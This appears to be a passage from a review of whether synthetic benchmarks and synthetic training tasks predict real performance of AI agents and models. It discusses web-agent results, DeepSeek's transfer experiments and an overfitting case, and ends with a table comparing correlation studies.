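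The agent with 9 billion parameters completed 63.4% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on live websites, compared with 34.1% for the previous version, Fara-7B. Awadallah and colleagues suggest that practice on the artificial sites and better methods for inventing tasks both contributed. But only 12.8% of the training data came from those sites, while 60.0% came from other web sessions. The researchers also used a stronger model to demonstrate the tasks and added new checks on its work, so it's unclear how much of the 29-point gain came from the artificial sites.

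The target benchmarks are more realistic than most because they use live websites, but the tasks are still test tasks, and language models judge whether the agent completed them. When the agent asks the user a question, the test software sends a fixed reply telling it to continue without inventing information. The same agent completed 86.6% of the tasks in another live-web benchmark, WebVoyager, and 32.3% in a third, WebTailBench, so it isn't obvious which figure a user should expect.

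DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model (2025) contains a better-controlled comparison. DeepSeek further trained one version of the model on synthetic agent tasks alone, and its results improved substantially on τ²-bench and on two tool-use benchmarks, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. A version trained only on programming and search tasks did not improve on these benchmarks. This is fairly good evidence that what the model learned from the synthetic tasks carried over to new ones.

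The improvement is weaker evidence about real work, because the target benchmarks are themselves partly synthetic. τ²-bench uses simulated customers and invented company records. The other two benchmarks use working software, such as GitHub, but researchers wrote the tasks. The improvement therefore shows transfer from one set of invented tasks to others, some of which use real tools.

Training can also make a synthetic score less useful. Lei and colleagues trained StarCoder-1B, which initially could not run their SQL queries, on a million randomly generated examples. It then did much better on tables from its training data than on new tables or new types of query, so its score on the familiar tables would have been a poor guide even to its performance on other synthetic tables.

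Developers could find out whether synthetic scores predict real ones by testing several agents, at several stages of training, on both new synthetic tasks and real ones. If the agents that improved most on the synthetic tasks also improved most on the real ones, the synthetic score would be a useful guide to progress. Awadallah and colleagues have already set aside some tasks in their artificial sites for testing, which could serve as the synthetic tasks in such a comparison.

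### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Comparison | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores** | | | |
| Gill and colleagues | Reading questions written by models and by people | Language models | Higher scores on the model-written questions |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Generated and existing data for three language tasks | Language models and other methods | Good match for identifying users' requests, poor for finding names |
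| **Rankings** | | | |
| Lei and colleagues | SQL queries and English questions about tables | 29 language models | Kendall 0.94 with matched queries, about 0.82 with random ones |
| Lei and colleagues | Looking up a value and difficult reasoning | Several language models | Low correlation, no figure given |
| Yen and colleagues | Finding a hidden fact and realistic long-document tasks | 59 language models | Synthetic tests not a reliable guide |
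| Ghazanfari and colleagues | Simulated and real video | 17 video models | Spearman 0.86 and 0.92, or 0.78 and 0.87 after allowing for size |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated and field seismic data | 24 methods in total, fewer per task | Kendall 0.73, 0.49, 0.38 and 0.24 |
| SIMPLER | Simulated and physical robots | Several robot controllers | Strong correlation |
| **Effects** | | | |
| Sha and colleagues | Supplying the right skill for invented rules and for details from papers | 4 language models without tools | From 0% to 72–100% with invented rules, and from 0% to 61–78% with details from papers |
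| **Training** | | | |
| Awadallah and colleagues | New and previous agents on live websites | 9B agent and its 7B predecessor | 63.4% against 34.1%, with several changes at once |
| DeepSeek | Further training on synthetic agent tasks | Versions of one model | Substantial gains on three partly synthetic benchmarks |
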